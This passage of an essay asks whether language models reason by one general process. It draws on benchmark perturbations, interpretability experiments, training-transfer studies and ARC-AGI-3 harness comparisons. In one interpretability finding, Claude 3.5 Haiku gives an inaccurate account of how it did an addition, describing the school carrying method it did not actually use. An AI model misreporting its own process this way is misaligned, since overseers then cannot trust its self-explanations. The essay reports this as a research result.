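A second change, adding a clause that has no bearing on the answer, had a much larger effect. In the seedling problem, such a clause might say that 6 of the surviving seedlings are shorter than the rest. Some models subtracted the irrelevant number, which here would give 11 in each row instead of 13. GPT-4o's score fell to about 63 per cent. The score of o1-preview, an early model trained to write out long working, fell to about 77 per cent. Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model, lost about 65 points.

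Changing the numbers tests whether a model relies on stored answers, and GPT-4o passed that test. Its trouble with the irrelevant clause suggests that it tends to use every number in a problem, which usually works because school problems seldom include numbers that pupils don't need. Children do the same. When researchers in Grenoble told pupils that a ship carried 26 sheep and 10 goats and asked how old the captain was, most of them combined the numbers. The result therefore shows that some of GPT-4o's correct answers depended on a shortcut, but not that it never reasoned.

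In 2024, Hugh Zhang and colleagues at Scale AI tested more directly for stored answers by writing about 1,200 new problems that matched GSM8K in style and difficulty. Some families of models scored up to 8 points lower on the new problems, and models that could more readily reproduce the old problems tended to have larger drops. The leading models of the time scored only slightly lower. Recall therefore contributed to the scores, but much more for some models than for others, so equal scores on the original benchmark could have had different causes.

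In 2025 Kaixuan Huang and colleagues altered 279 competition problems so that the original solution method failed. The model o1-mini scored about 16 points lower on the altered problems. This drop is harder to interpret because the new method may be more difficult, but the researchers also found models applying the old method where it no longer worked.

Models show similar weaknesses in other subjects. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* reports that slight rewording has changed models' moral judgements and their answers about what other people believe, and that models are sensitive to the order in which they receive information. The survey is from 2026, but it illustrates progress with models from 2024, such as GPT-4o and o1-mini. Højer's case relies partly on failures of this sort, so it is weaker for newer models, whose results may be quite different.

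A more demanding test for 2026 models is to make the whole problem new. ARC-AGI-3, from the non-profit ARC Prize, consists of small puzzle games without instructions, so players have to discover the rules and the goal by trying things. The score compares how many actions a player uses with how many people needed, so it is not simply the share of games solved. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published in September 2026, gives OpenAI's model 62.7 per cent on games outside the public set, under ARC Prize's standard procedure. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had scored 7.8 per cent. Stored solutions do not explain Astra's score well, since it had to work out unfamiliar games as it played. But the games do not test whether an irrelevant clause would still mislead it, and success on them could depend on several different mechanisms.

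### Looking inside the model

Researchers can test whether a model relies on a shortcut by altering the problems and checking its answers. They can also change the model's internal states while it works and see how this affects the answer, which is the experiment needed under the functional reading of "reasoning".

In "On the Biology of a Large Language Model" (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it answered "Austin". Inside the model they found a pattern of activity that represented Texas. When they replaced it with the pattern for California, the model answered "Sacramento", so its answer depended on the intermediate step of identifying the state. But they also found a direct route from Dallas to Austin that bypassed Texas. The model used both recall and inference, so there may be no simple way to say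 which one produced the answer.

When the same model added 36 and 59, one route estimated the size of the sum while another worked out that it must end in 5, and together they gave 95. Asked by the researchers how it had done this, the model described the school method of carrying the one, which was not the process it had used. "Arithmetic Without Algorithms" (2024), by Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues, had already traced arithmetic in other models to many small components, each of which responds to a simple pattern, such as a result that falls within a certain range. Such a process can be reliable, but it looks more like Godfrey Thomson's many elements than like a general ability.

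Some components serve several tasks. The part of Claude that handled numbers ending in 6 and 9 was also active when the model had to work out the year of a journal's volume. Jack Merullo and colleagues compared how the much older GPT-2 performed two tasks that look different. In one, it completed a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", and in the other, it named the colour of an object from a list. The tasks shared about 78 per cent of the attention heads involved, which are components that move information from one part of a text to another. When the researchers adjusted four heads to behave in the colour task as they did in the sentence task, the model's accuracy rose from about 50 to 94 per cent. This is good evidence of a shared mechanism, but both tasks involve choosing the right word to copy from a text, which is only a small part of what people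 call reasoning.

In several models, Yihuai Hong and colleagues (2025) identified a direction, meaning a particular combination of internal activity, that distinguished problems requiring inference from questions requiring recall. Pushing the activity along this direction improved the models' performance on reasoning tasks. This result favours a common cause more than most of the others do, but it does not show that one process solves all the problems. The direction might turn on several different processes, as the main switch in a workshop turns on the saw, the drill and the lathe.

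Merullo and other colleagues looked instead for divisions in "From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature" (2025). They expected the parts of a model that matter for many different texts to differ from those that matter for only a few, and they removed parts of the second kind. The model lost most of its ability to recite passages from its training data. It also got worse at arithmetic and at recalling facts, but its performance hardly changed on tests of logic or on questions that supplied the facts it needed. Since engineers usually count both arithmetic and logic as reasoning, the result counts against "reasoning" being a single process. It fits well with there being several mechanisms, with arithmetic closer to recall than its usual label suggests.

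Laura Ruis and colleagues (2024) traced two models' answers back to 5 million training documents and reached a more favourable view of arithmetic. For factual questions, the most influential documents often contained the answer, and different questions depended on different documents. For mathematical questions, the influential documents seldom contained the answer but often showed how to carry out the procedure, and the same documents influenced other questions of the same type. This difference separates learned procedures from stored answers, but because the overlap in documents held mainly within each type of problem, it does not support the idea that models use one procedure for all reasoning.

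Lindsey and colleagues said their method gave a satisfying account of only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and all the models in these studies were smaller or older than the leading models of 2026.

### Training on one thing and testing another

If a single process produces success on all reasoning tasks, training that improves it should raise scores on all of them. In 2025, Maggie Huan and colleagues examined more than 20 models that developers had trained to reason, and found that most of those that improved greatly at mathematics improved little at other tasks. They then trained one model, Qwen3-14B, on mathematics alone in two ways. Training it to imitate worked solutions often made it worse at other tasks, while reinforcement learning, in which the model tries problems and is adjusted according to whether its answers are right, improved it at other tasks as well.

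There is some transfer, but it depends on the training method as well as the subject. This is hard to explain by a simple common cause, because both methods improved performance in mathematics. A defender of the common cause could reply that imitation taught the model to reproduce a style of solution and only reinforcement improved its reasoning. That is plausible, but the defender needs independent evidence of when reasoning has improved. Otherwise, every failure of transfer could be counted as a case in which no reasoning was learned.

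Whether training on one kind of problem helps with another also depends on the subject. Zhoujun Cheng and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train models on six kinds of problem, with about 92,000 examples. The models improved readily at mathematics, code and science when trained on other subjects, but improved substantially at logic puzzles, simulations and questions about tables only when the training included problems of the same type. The researchers attributed the difference to the text the models had already been trained on, which contains a great deal of mathematics, code and science.

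On this explanation, some apparent transfer occurs because training brings out abilities that a model already had. For example, in 2025 Rulin Shao and colleagues trained a mathematical version of Qwen2.5 with random rewards, which carried no information about whether its answers were right. Its score on a mathematics benchmark still rose by about 21 points, compared with 29 points when the rewards were correct. Random rewards did little for models from other families. The training had apparently encouraged an approach that suited this model, such as writing out computer code. A gain on a second task may therefore come from a change in the model's approach rather than an improvement in any process that the two tasks share.

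Together with the studies of internal mechanisms, these results make a single common cause unlikely. A mere index of unrelated skills is also unlikely, because some components and some training help with several tasks. A property cluster or several partly shared mechanisms would fit better, and which of these is right depends on what keeps the abilities together. Much of that is probably outside the models, since companies train them on mathematics, code and science together and then make them larger, which helps with all three. If so, a high score in mathematics is a good sign of ability in code only as long as companies keep developing the two together. The contrast between Claude and Gemini suggests that the link can already weaken.

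*The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning* describes reasoning as a family of behaviours that depend partly on external memory and on how people run the test. If so, it may be unclear which system a test score describes.

### One model, two scores

ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 with two harnesses, which are programs that show the model each state of the game and pass on its moves. With the Standard harness, Astra carried forward only the notes it chose to write. With the Provider Adapter harness, OpenAI's software also preserved the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condensed the history when it grew long. Astra's best score was 62.7 per cent with the Standard harness and 99.9 per cent with the Provider Adapter harness. These scores came from different settings for how much the model reasons before acting, so comparing the harnesses at the same setting is fairer.

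| Reasoning setting | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

OpenAI had complained about the standard procedure in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. On the public games, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3 per cent with this harness and 38.3 per cent when it could keep its reasoning and a condensed history. OpenAI concluded that much of the model's confusion came from the harness's settings.

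The two Astra scores could be readings of one quantity, as when mercury and alcohol thermometers disagree in the same bath. That quantity would be an ability of the model itself, which the harness helps or hinders. OpenAI's complaint treats forgetting as a disturbance that makes the standard score too low. ARC Prize thinks a system with human-like general intelligence should be able to manage with its own notes. On that view, deciding what to write down is part of the ability, and the adapter does some of the work for the model. The scores cannot settle this disagreement because each side describes the ability differently.

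Comparing several models on both harnesses would help. If both ranked the models in the same order, the scores could reflect one quantity on differently spaced scales. If the order changed, the harnesses would seem to measure different things, as scratch and dent tests do. Comparing Astra's own settings is not enough, because with the adapter they all score between 96.7 and 99.9 per cent, which leaves almost no room for differences. A comparison that mixes harnesses would not help either. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9 with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8, although Sol's score came from the Standard harness. Astra scores 62.7 with that harness.

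The two scores are better understood as measurements of two different systems. If reasoning requires later states to depend on earlier ones, a system must keep the earlier states long enough to use them. Suppose a person works out that 39 seedlings survived, then forgets everything except what she wrote on a card. If she wrote "39", she can still divide by 3, but if she wrote only "subtract the frost", she has to start again. Her arithmetic is no worse, but she and the card together do less well than she does with her memory intact. Astra's trained parameters were the same in both tests, but it could use more of its earlier work in one than in the other.

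Even with the Standard harness, the system therefore consists of the model and its notes. Astra recorded the state of the games in its own compact code, with details such as the turn, its position on the grid, whether it was carrying anything and which way it was facing. Researchers could change the position in a note and see whether the next move changed to match, much as Lindsey and colleagues replaced Texas with California. ARC Prize could not do this with the reasoning that the Provider Adapter preserves, because OpenAI keeps it hidden.
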